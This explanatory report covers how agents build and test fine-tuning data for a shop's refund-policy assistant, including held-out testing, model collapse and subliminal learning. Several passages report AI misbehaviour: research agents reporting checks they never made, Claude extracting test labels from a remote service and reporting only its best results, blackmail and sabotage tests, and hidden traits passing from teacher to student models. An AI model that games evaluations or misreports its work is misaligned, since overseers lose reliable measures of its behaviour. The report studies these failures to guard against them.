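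Kulikov and colleagues built Autodata to do a data scientist's job, but they argue that removing people completely is "unlikely to be desirable" at present, because the data so strongly affect what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They would prefer people and agents to do the research together, which they call co-improvement. This is a judgment rather than a finding, since they did not compare versions of their system with and without people.

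In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) let agents make all the research decisions about which data to use. A person reviews the final strategy, along with results from a held-out evaluation that the agents never see, and decides whether to adopt it. Keeping that evaluation separate proved useful because later strategies that scored higher on the agents' own tests did not always do better on the held-out ones.

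The evidence is strongest against having people skim every example and click "approve" as a last filter, and much weaker against asking them what the policy means or having them label a small sample blind. Only the owner can settle a case that the policy leaves open. For a three-rule policy, answering questions about its meaning and labeling the sample may together take only an hour of the owner's time and a day of the manager's.

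### Records and legal duties

Each example should have a record of the policy version, its cell and clause, the exact teacher model and the prompt. It should also include the judges' verdicts, each reviewer's blind answer, the final decision and who made it. If the shop later cuts its refund period to 14 days, the agent can use these records to find every affected example. If the teacher turns out to have a fault that no reader could have seen in its text, the team will at least know which examples it wrote.

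The agent should not be able to alter these records, because agents sometimes report checks they never made. In Ding and colleagues' system, agents propose updates, but a separate control program validates and saves them. The system keeps each finding linked to the experiment that produced it, and for later decisions it keeps a fixed copy of the information available at the time.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act's duties for these providers took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the official template for the summary covers public and private datasets, material scraped from the web,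 user data and synthetic data. The level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model do not have to publish such a summary. Under guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Fine-tuning on two thousand refund examples would use far less than that.

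Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, have stricter duties. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers how they collect, label and clean their data, and requires datasets to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the data governance duties themselves did not change.

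Developers preparing for those dates still lack much of the detailed guidance. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. A refund assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the AI Act probably does not require the shop to keep any records of its training data. The shop must still tell customers they are talking to an AI, and data protection law applies if the examples include real customers' details.

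## Trial fine-tuning and what it shows about the data

Reviewers can read every example in a dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it. The result also depends on the model's earlier behavior, the other data in the mix, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A team can measure the combined effect by fine-tuning a model on the data in a trial run and comparing its test results with those of the original model.

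While building A3, the Automated Alignment Agent, in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues got two results that reading the data alone would not have predicted. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on a published dataset meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The model became more sycophantic in the researchers' own tests and on an outside benchmark. They also trained another open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with settings that had worked for Qwen. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%, close to the score expected from guessing on ten-option questions.

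Trials are fairly cheap because most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. For each large table of numbers W inside the model, training leaves W unchanged and learns two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product corrects it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization*, Luo, Ru and colleagues (2026) needed only one to two hours to generate a dataset, train an 8-billion-parameter model on it and test the result.

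Small differences between trials may be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on ten different random selections from the same pool, its average score ranged from 31.5 to 32.5. If the scores from two versions of the refund data are that close, the shop should repeat both runs before preferring one version.

### How A3 works

A3 starts from a single conversation in which a model misbehaves, such as one found by an automated auditing tool. A model describes what in the request seems to cause the failure, and this description becomes the first hypothesis. Each later hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation, and defines a new category of requests that might cause the same failure.

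For the shop, the first example could be a conversation in which the assistant refunded the opened photo editor. The next hypothesis might be that the assistant also refunds an opened program when the customer mentions years of loyalty. Another might keep the loyal customer but replace the program with a game bought as a present. The agent sees how often the model failed under every earlier hypothesis, so it can explore further where failures are common.

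For each hypothesis, A3 generates 20 requests that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless counterparts, which form contrast pairs. In the sycophancy experiment, the user in a harmful request rejects a correct answer, while the user in a harmless one correctly points out a mistake. A model that always stands firm or always gives in will fail half of the tests. Ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses per round, produced a total of roughly 2,000 to 2,400 requests for each problem.

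The agent then divides the material into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for out-of-distribution (OOD) testing. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, while the OOD requests come from clearly different ones, such as the most complicated. If the agent split all the requests at random, almost every test request would closely resemble some in the training set, and a high score might mean only that the model had learned those few situations.

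A second agent handles the fine-tuning. It chooses the learning rate, the LoRA settings, the number of passes through the data and the weight of each hypothesis. It also decides how much ordinary training data to add. This ordinary data consists of the model's own earlier replies to general prompts, which help it to keep answering such prompts as it did before. After each run, the agent reads a log of all the previous ones and chooses new settings. Zhang and colleagues gave it 30 rounds and three measures to balance:

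- The safety failure rate is the share of harmful requests on which the model misbehaves. The target was below 5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which the model is too defensive. The agent had to make this as low as possible.
- General ability is the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks, which could fall by no more than 1%.

The first two measures often conflict, because a model that refuses more readily will have fewer safety failures but more false positives. The researchers therefore looked for runs that no other run beat on both measures.

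### What A3 achieved

The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B performed on outside benchmarks before and after training. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions.

| Problem | Benchmark for that problem | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% → 42.0% | 52.9% → 52.4% | 31.5% → 33.5% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% → 70.4% | 52.9% → 52.4% | 31.5% → 31.2% |

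Both improvements are large and were measured on benchmarks written by other researchers, so they are better evidence than the results of A3's own tests. The model showed no clear loss of general ability, but the margins of error on the ability scores were more than 2 percentage points, too wide to confirm that any loss stayed within 1%.

The outside sycophancy result is much worse than the one on A3's own OOD requests, where Zhang and colleagues report a failure rate of 5.3% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. The two tests may define sycophancy differently, but the gap still suggests that A3's OOD requests were not very different from its training data, perhaps because the same agent generated both. A team that uses an agent to write its tests should also include tests from another source.

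For the jailbreak problem, the researchers report results for a simpler rival method, which generated ten times as many requests as it needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst replies, and trained the model on corrected versions of those replies. The failure rate was 19% on the validation requests and 12.7% on the OOD requests, missing the 5% target on both. A3 did better, which the researchers attribute to its adaptive search for failures and its repeated adjustment of the mixture.

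Llama-3.1-8B was harder to improve. It lost general ability so easily that the agent used 85% of the training budget for ordinary data and 15% for sycophancy data. The failure rate fell by just over 2 percentage points and the false positive rate by just over 6. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety examples to a model's general training data instead of retraining a finished chat model. A shop that buys a finished model cannot do this, so it may have to accept a weaker result or choose a different model.

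### How well agents revise data

Several studies have tested whether an agent can use trial results to improve a dataset. They hold the model and most or all of the training procedure constant, so the agent can raise the score mainly by changing the data.

Kang and colleagues gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples and ten rounds to choose the best 10,000. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 33.7, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published selection methods. Random selection averaged 31.9, and training on the whole pool gave 37.1. Part of Claude Code's lead over random selection comes from keeping the best of ten rounds. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, which is 1.2 points below Claude Code.

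The agents reached these scores with a narrow search. In one typical session, the agent first balanced the sources in the pool, then spent most of its rounds adjusting how much came from each one. Only 27% of rounds involved a different kind of selection method. Giving the agent a list of possible strategies raised this share to 43% but hardly changed the scores. Requiring it to adapt a published method in every round raised the share to 67%. Those sessions averaged only 34.0, with scores ranging from 32.6 to 34.9, the best result overall. Requiring the agent to cite evidence for every change much improved its notes but lowered its average score.

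Anthropic's automated researchers chose both the training method and the data, and their proposals were similarly narrow. According to Anthropic, 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. An agent working on the refund data might likewise keep changing the number of examples in each cell when the problem is that the replies in one cell give the wrong reason. Someone should read the trained model's mistakes as well as the agent's summary of them.

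Luo and colleagues tested agents that wrote new data instead of selecting it. Each agent wrote a program that called a fixed teacher model, trained a fixed student model on the output, and received the student's score and some of its mistakes. With GPT-5.2 as the agent and no example questions, one attempt raised the student's scores by an average of 40.7% across science, code and finance, and repeated attempts raised them by 57.3%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to about 31% would count as a 57% improvement.

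Most of the improvement came in the first 8 to 15 rounds. The questions and answers became more varied, but the quality of the answers hardly changed. If the same holds for policy data, repeated trials will help an agent fill gaps in coverage but will do less to correct a teacher that writes poor replies.

The same study compared the agent's data with data that people had a larger part in making.

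| Source of the training data | Relative gain |
|---|---|
| Pipeline designed by people, with no source questions | 65.8% |
| Agent, with no source questions | 76.8% |
| Science dataset collected by people | 85.0% |
| Agent, starting from questions in that dataset | 93.2% |

The agent's figures are for its best submission in a long search, so they are probably somewhat too high. The comparison still supports giving an agent some real material to start from. For a shop, that would be a few hundred real customer messages with personal details removed.

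Some of the failures would have been easy to prevent. One agent devoted half of its science data to five narrow topics, and the student model did worse on the rest of the subject. Counting the examples per topic would have revealed this before any training. Another agent changed the numbers in programming problems by search-and-replace, without noticing that some of them controlled how the programs worked. A person reading a few dozen examples would probably have caught the mistake. For most of the models, the most common reason for an invalid submission was that the agent had filtered its data and never checked how much was left.

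A search can also continue after it has stopped helping. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on six benchmarks. The agents improved on their first valid attempt in 58% of the 24 cases. Of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower one. Some decline is expected, because no search can finish above its own best score, but a team that takes the last version will often take a worse one. The agent should save every version of the data along with the model trained on it.

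### Tests inside and outside the loop

The best score among many versions tends to overstate how good the winning version is. Suppose an agent produces 30 versions of the refund data that are all equally good, and each trained model has a true success rate of 90%. On a test of 200 cases, chance typically moves a score by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the 30 scores were independent, the highest would on average be about twice that far above the true rate, so the winning version would seem to have a success rate of about 94%. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because all the versions are tested on the same 200 cases and their scores partly rise and fall together, but it still grows with the number of versions.

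An agent can also learn what a particular test rewards. Ding and colleagues guard against both problems with two kinds of test. The agent sees its scores on the in-loop test and uses them to revise its strategy. A held-out test measures the chosen model, and the agent never sees that test's questions or scores. If anyone uses a held-out result to guide a revision, that test becomes part of the loop, and the revised version needs a new held-out test.

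In one experiment, agents chose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The in-loop test was the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one of the held-out tests was the 2025 edition. The score was the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three searches.

| | Earlier in the search | End of the search |
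|---|---|---|
| In-loop score (AIME 2024) | 47.8% | 54.4% |
| Held-out score (AIME 2025) | 46.7% (its peak) | 41.1% |

Each edition has only 30 problems, so the in-loop score rose by two problems and the held-out score fell by fewer than two. This is weak evidence that the later data were worse and stronger evidence that they were no better, although the agents' own scores suggested steady progress. The final held-out score was still well above the 33.3% for randomly chosen data, so the search as a whole had helped.

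Other studies found closer agreement. Luo and colleagues showed the agent a quarter of the test questions and hid the rest, and scores on the two sets largely rose and fell together. The hidden questions came from the same benchmarks as the visible ones, which makes agreement more likely. A policy team may not see the same agreement if its hidden test uses different kinds of conversation from the visible one.

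A policy team may also find Ding and colleagues' method of analysing trial results useful. One agent analysed each result without knowing what the change was meant to achieve, so the intended outcome was less likely to bias its analysis. Another compared the analysis with the original hypothesis and recorded what the team had learned. In a programming task, earlier trials suggested that repetition in the training solutions was harmful but that choosing shorter solutions did not help. The agents then replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of about the same length, which raised the in-loop score from 44.9% to 48.1%.

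The separation works only if the agent cannot reach the held-out test. Anthropic found that Claude, working as a research agent, could cheat by extracting the test labels from a remote service and by reporting only its best results. It had another Claude model check about 1,600 transcripts for such behaviour. The shop's data agent should have no access to the computer that stores the final test, and a person or a separate program should run that test.

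Some evidence suggests that genuine gains can carry over to other tests and larger models. Anthropic reports that the best methods from its automated researchers also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

### Training data that resemble the test

A test can lose its value even if no test question enters the training set. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on well-reasoned replies to scenarios that resembled their blackmail and sabotage tests, and misconduct on those tests fell from 22% to as little as 1%.

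Their separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct, showed no such improvement. The model had learned to behave well in situations like the tests, but its behaviour elsewhere had changed little. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes a test worse at detecting bad behaviour without removing much of that behaviour. A team that looked only at the 1% would have released the model with more confidence than the training justified.

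Anthropic used these test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scenarios, but it fits the audit results.

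The "difficult advice" conversations reduced misconduct by about as much, and they are better evidence of a general improvement. They do not resemble the tests, so the model cannot have succeeded by recognising the situation. However, the researchers compared many datasets by their scores on those three tests, so by Ding and colleagues' standard the tests were part of the process of developing the data. The model's better result on a broader alignment assessment is therefore more convincing than its scores on the three tests.

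Kutasov and colleagues think training on test-like data suits narrow problems, such as a single known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, because the test then covers nearly everything the team wants to fix. A refund policy is also narrow, and the shop's training data should include ordinary refund requests. But if the same teacher writes the training and test messages, both may take the same form, beginning "Hi, I bought this" and then giving the date and the product's condition. A model could do very well on such a test and still refund opened software when a customer mentions the open box at the end of a long complaint about delivery.

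More variety in the training data can reduce this dependence on form. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chats containing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model did not need, and varied the system prompts, but kept the users' messages the same. Adding these chats to the training made the model improve somewhat faster on the misconduct tests, which involve tools and are quite unlike the chats.

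### What the trained model should pass

Before release, the shop should run four kinds of checks on the trained model. It should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because a team that has spent weeks on a dataset can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

| Check | What the shop would test | What to try if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out policy cases | New requests from all 32 cells, ideally by people or a different model | Look for wrong, missing or repetitive examples in the cells with errors |
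| OOD cases | A message in Spanish, a long email that mentions the open box in its last line, a refund request in the middle of a chat about delivery | Vary the form of the training messages and explain the rule in more replies |
| Over-refusal | Sealed software with a recent receipt, questions about how to install a program | Add more permitted near-misses |
| General ability | Questions about products and delivery, simple arithmetic, a public benchmark | Add ordinary data, lower the learning rate or make fewer passes through the data |

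For the policy cases, the shop should also test the original model with the three rules in its prompt. If that model does equally well, the shop may not need fine-tuning. For sycophancy, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked clearly better than prompting. The failure rate on the OOD requests was 5.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 35% for a version of A3 that put 20 chosen examples in the prompt. A model can probably pick up three short rules from a prompt more easily than a general resistance to pressure.

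The shop should report over-refusal next to the policy score, since a model that refuses every refund would get every forbidden case right. It can do this by testing contrast pairs and counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. If a model gets 95% of each side right and its errors are independent, it passes about 90% of the pairs.

General ability needs several tests because one skill can decline while another improves. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for five subjects at once. With the best agent, one 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.9 percentage points in code and lost 4.4 in mathematics. An average over the subjects would have hidden the loss. Another model's score in medicine rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, but part of that gain came from learning to end its answers with the letter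 of an option, as the test required. The shop should read some of the answers behind any large change in a score, including a gain.

When the shop later retrains an assistant that customers already use, it should also check that the new version still gets right what the old one did. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that accepts a retrained model only if it gets no more than two previously correct test answers wrong. The limit is a fixed number instead of a percentage, so a larger test does not allow more mistakes. The system also takes 10–20% of its new training data from the old set. On the company's own benchmark, the system improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios, while simple retraining lost as much as 43 points. The shop could keep 200 real customer questions for this check and have the returns manager read every answer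 that changes from right to wrong.

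## Errors and loss of variety when models learn from model output

A shop that retrains its assistant every year needs a new set of examples each time. A data agent could get them from a strong teacher model, build on last year's synthetic set, or have the current assistant write them. In each case a model learns from model output, so it can copy the mistakes of the model that wrote the examples, and the examples can cover less than real customers will ask about. Both problems can grow if each round of data comes from a model trained on the previous round.

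### Copied mistakes and missing cases

If the teacher wrongly approves the refund in a random 10% of photo-editor cases, the student will probably still refuse most of the time. But if the teacher wrongly approves it whenever the software was a gift, the student can learn that as a rule, and ten times as many examples would only reinforce it.

Students can also make mistakes that their teachers did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small students trained on a teacher's output are prone to hallucination, or stating invented facts, and often fail on rare knowledge. One likely reason is that the teacher's replies contain facts the student never learned, so the student copies the teacher's confident tone without the knowledge. A shop's AI assistant should therefore look up a kettle's warranty instead of learning it from examples.

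Rare cases disappear because models favour common ones. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that even a perfect model of real text would generate too much of the most typical text. In its tests, a small fine-tuned Llama model was also much more confident about text it had written than about unseen text.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

A simple example of model collapse uses one number per customer, the length of their message in words. Suppose these lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. A program fits a normal distribution to M of the lengths, draws M new lengths from the fit, discards the old ones and repeats.

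The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean:

σ̂² = (1/M) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)².

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is a little too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/M)σ². Every round shrinks the variance by the same factor, and after k rounds the expected variance is

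(1 − 1/M)ᵏ σ².

With M = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in any single run still eventually shrinks to zero. Random changes multiply from round to round, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. The fitted mean also drifts randomly, so the messages could end up clustered around 25 words or 36.

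*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, M. With 2,000 messages per round, the expected variance would take about 2,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value.

### Why exceptions disappear first

At the start, 16% of the messages are longer than 40 words and about 1 in 740 are longer than 60. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays at 30 words, these shares fall to 5% and about 1 in 3 million, so the longest messages almost disappear.

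Rare kinds of request can also disappear. If an exception comes up once in 2,000 requests, a random set of 2,000 examples has a 37% chance (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) of leaving it out. A model trained on a set without the exception will never generate it if the model only reproduces the frequencies in its data.

Suresh and colleagues calculated how this risk grows with each round. If the original data contain λ examples of an exception, the chance that the exception has disappeared by round k is about e^(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ). The table applies the formula to the shop's 2,000 examples.

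| Original examples of the exception | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 62 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last row is the average number of examples per cell in the shop's plan. A plan of cases therefore protects the exceptions it lists, especially if the agent refills every cell in each round. It does not protect details outside the plan, such as a customer having received the software as a gift or writing in Welsh.

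Unlike a table of frequencies, a real language model can draw on its earlier training to write about situations missing from the fine-tuning data. The formula is therefore a better guide to which cases are at risk than to how quickly they disappear.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their main results in *Nature* the following year. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity on test text fell from 115 to 34, where a lower score means the model predicts the words better. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations.

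They repeated this for nine rounds. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by roughly 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round, performance declined only slightly, although they also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five.

Given a passage about church towers, the ninth model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The generated text became more typical overall, but later models also wrote strange sequences that the first model would never have produced. Discouraging repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

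The researchers probably sped up the decline by generating text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random. That alone removed some variety in every round. But the experiment used fine-tuning, so it is more relevant to policy data than studies that train models from scratch.

### Keeping the original data

Most of the early studies discarded all the old data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the old data and adding to it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Test error rose for every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data.

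They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, in which each model learns from noisy predictions made by earlier ones. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Number of models in the sequence | Replace all data each round | Replace with a larger synthetic set each round | Keep everything and add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
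| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | π²/6, or about 1.64 |

When data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their random error moves the fitted model by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total squared error stays bounded. When new data replace the old, each round's error counts in full. The middle column shows that larger datasets help but do not limit the error unless the developer also keeps the original data.

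In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) revisited Shumailov and colleagues' settings. For the normal distribution with 100 new samples per round, the expected variance levels off at about 98% of its original value when all the data is kept. They found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples.

Researchers also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. Performance got worse slowly and usually levelled off. An organization would be doing the same if it saved all its old datasets but trained on a sample of 2,000 examples each year.

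Models can lose some variety even when their average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces, and even those that kept the original photographs in their training data seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" TinyStories. A fixed dataset from a good teacher can therefore keep later rounds stable, just as human data can. But it also keeps them close to what the teacher wrote, including any mistakes.

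### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same result as evidence that keeping data prevents collapse.

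Schaeffer and colleagues think synthetic data is unlikely to ruin future large models, because developers do not throw away their real data. They still expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how quickly. Their forecast is about the first, large round of training, so it applies only indirectly to a small fine-tuning set.

Later theory has narrowed down the conditions under which models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, given standard statistical assumptions and enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases, without those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that collapse depends on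 whether any of a model's data can be traced back to an unstable source, and that a model trained entirely on the output of a stable model does not collapse.

Much recent work is about checking synthetic data in each round before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset. A good verifier can improve results this way because it adds information the generating model lacks.

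The verifier's own mistakes then limit how far verification can reduce error. For a linear regression model, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) divides the error after a verified round into random variation, which shrinks as the amount of verified data grows, and error from the verifier, which more data does not remove. For the shop, a script that works out the refund decision from the facts is excellent at verifying decisions but does not help maintain variety. A judge that scores tidy messages slightly higher could make the data tidier every year.

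Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" because developers can largely avoid it with human data, varied teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters. This seems right about severe collapse, but rare exceptions can still be lost if a careless duplicate check or an overly strict judge removes the examples that contain them.

### A single round from a stronger teacher

The shop's first dataset involves no repeated rounds, so most of this theory does not apply to it. However, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) cites a result that, after even one round, an estimate based on synthetic data has twice the variance of one based on the real data behind it. This matters little with a strong teacher, because the teacher learned from far more text than the shop will ever own and the agent can generate extra examples cheaply. The shop should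 worry more about copied mistakes and missing cases, which it can look for in the first dataset.

A loop begins when the current assistant writes the training examples for its successor, or when the agent puts last year's synthetic messages in the teacher's prompt as examples to imitate. Repeating the exercise next year with the same teacher and policy does not create a loop, because the teacher has not learned from the shop's data.

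A loop can also form within one project if the agent keeps refilling a cell by imitating examples it has already accepted. Ten refills can then act like ten rounds of training on model output. Self-Instruct reduced this risk by using mostly human-written tasks as the examples in each prompt.

The advice to keep all old data doesn't fully apply when a policy changes, because old replies may break the new rules. The agent should keep the old customer messages, which preserve variety, and have the teacher model write new replies to them.

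### Narrower language and opinions

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues (2024) found that variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all declined from one generation of repeated training to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a model becomes more fragile when its synthetic data come from a few sources instead of many.

Generated text can lack variety even in the first round, as with the stock openings in Lowet and Kurzeja's prompts and the similar judgments of Dong and colleagues' simulated raters. These cases do not show how much one round of fine-tuning narrows a student model's output.

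Average scores are a poor way to detect the loss. If 1% of refund requests involve opened, faulty software and the assistant gets them all wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The shop should therefore report results for its rarest exceptions separately. It should also compare new synthetic messages with both real messages and last year's synthetic set.

Using several teacher models may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies the benefit of training a varied group of models instead of one. Teachers from different companies can still share habits, so they do not fully replace material from real customers.

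### How much human data to mix in

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mixtures with different amounts of original and synthetic data. With 1,024 or fewer original examples, adding some synthetic ones improved the model's predictions of held-out original text, and the best number to add was about 1,000. With more than 1,024 original examples, synthetic data almost always made the predictions worse. Removing all the synthetic data sometimes improved predictions more than doubling the original data did.

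Considered separately, the number of original examples explained 59% of the variation in results and their share of the dataset explained 34%, which is a reason to doubt any rule based only on a percentage. The model generated the synthetic data itself, and the researchers filtered it only for length, so a stronger teacher and better checks might change the turning point.

Several popular percentages come from results much narrower than the rules based on them. The rule that 10% real data is enough is consistent with the *Nature* experiment, but that experiment tested only one tiny model over nine rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from other work that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to stop collapse.

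*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each round adds equal amounts of new real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is 1/φ, or about 62%, where φ is the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) derives the same number for one type of regression and finds that the best weight for real data is at least 50% in all the settings it covers. Both results are for statistical models that receive new real data in every round, so they don't show that 62% of a fine-tuning dataset should be human-written.

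The warnings about tiny amounts of synthetic data need similar care. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even 1% can be enough for collapse, by which they mean that larger and larger datasets stop improving the model. In the simplest version of their theory, synthetic data add an error of about

p² × mismatch,

where p is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data cannot remove this error, but at p = 1% it is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be with entirely synthetic data. The theory also counts any data that differ from real use as synthetic, so human-written messages from another shop could have the same effect.

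Pan (2026), in *Synthetic Data Pipelines That Don't Collapse*, says the *Nature* study found measurable harm from 1 synthetic sample in 1,000. The *Nature* article contains no such result. Its language models trained on either entirely synthetic data or synthetic data mixed with 10% of the original text.

A shop with a few hundred real customer messages should probably use them all, except those needed for testing, and add synthetic ones for the cells they do not cover. It should be more careful with the replies its staff wrote. Kazdan and colleagues scored their models on how well they predicted the original text, but the shop wants its assistant to follow the policy even where staff did not. If an employee once refunded opened software to calm an angry customer, the dataset should include the customer's message with a new reply. The shop should also add new real messages each year, because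 they can include products and complaints missing from earlier datasets.

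## Flaws that reviewers cannot see in the data

A careful reader can spot a reply that wrongly refunds opened software, but some flaws are not visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up one of its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to that trait. In emergent misalignment, training on examples with a narrow fault, such as insecure code, changes how the student behaves on unrelated subjects. A reader could find the bad examples but would not expect this effect.

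### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in July 2025. According to Hughes in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, *Nature* published the study in 2026. In the main experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues short lists of numbers. A program discards any continuation that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student model starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt. After training on the numbers, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

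In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher model that favoured cats and 25,800 lists. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when they trained it through the smallest possible LoRA add-on (rank 1), but 3% when they trained all its weights. They recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, because some students that don't name the animal as their favourite still mention it when asked for a short story.

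Training on any list of numbers might shift a model's preferences a little, so researchers also train control students on output from a teacher with a neutral prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) included these controls and found subliminal learning in every task tested.

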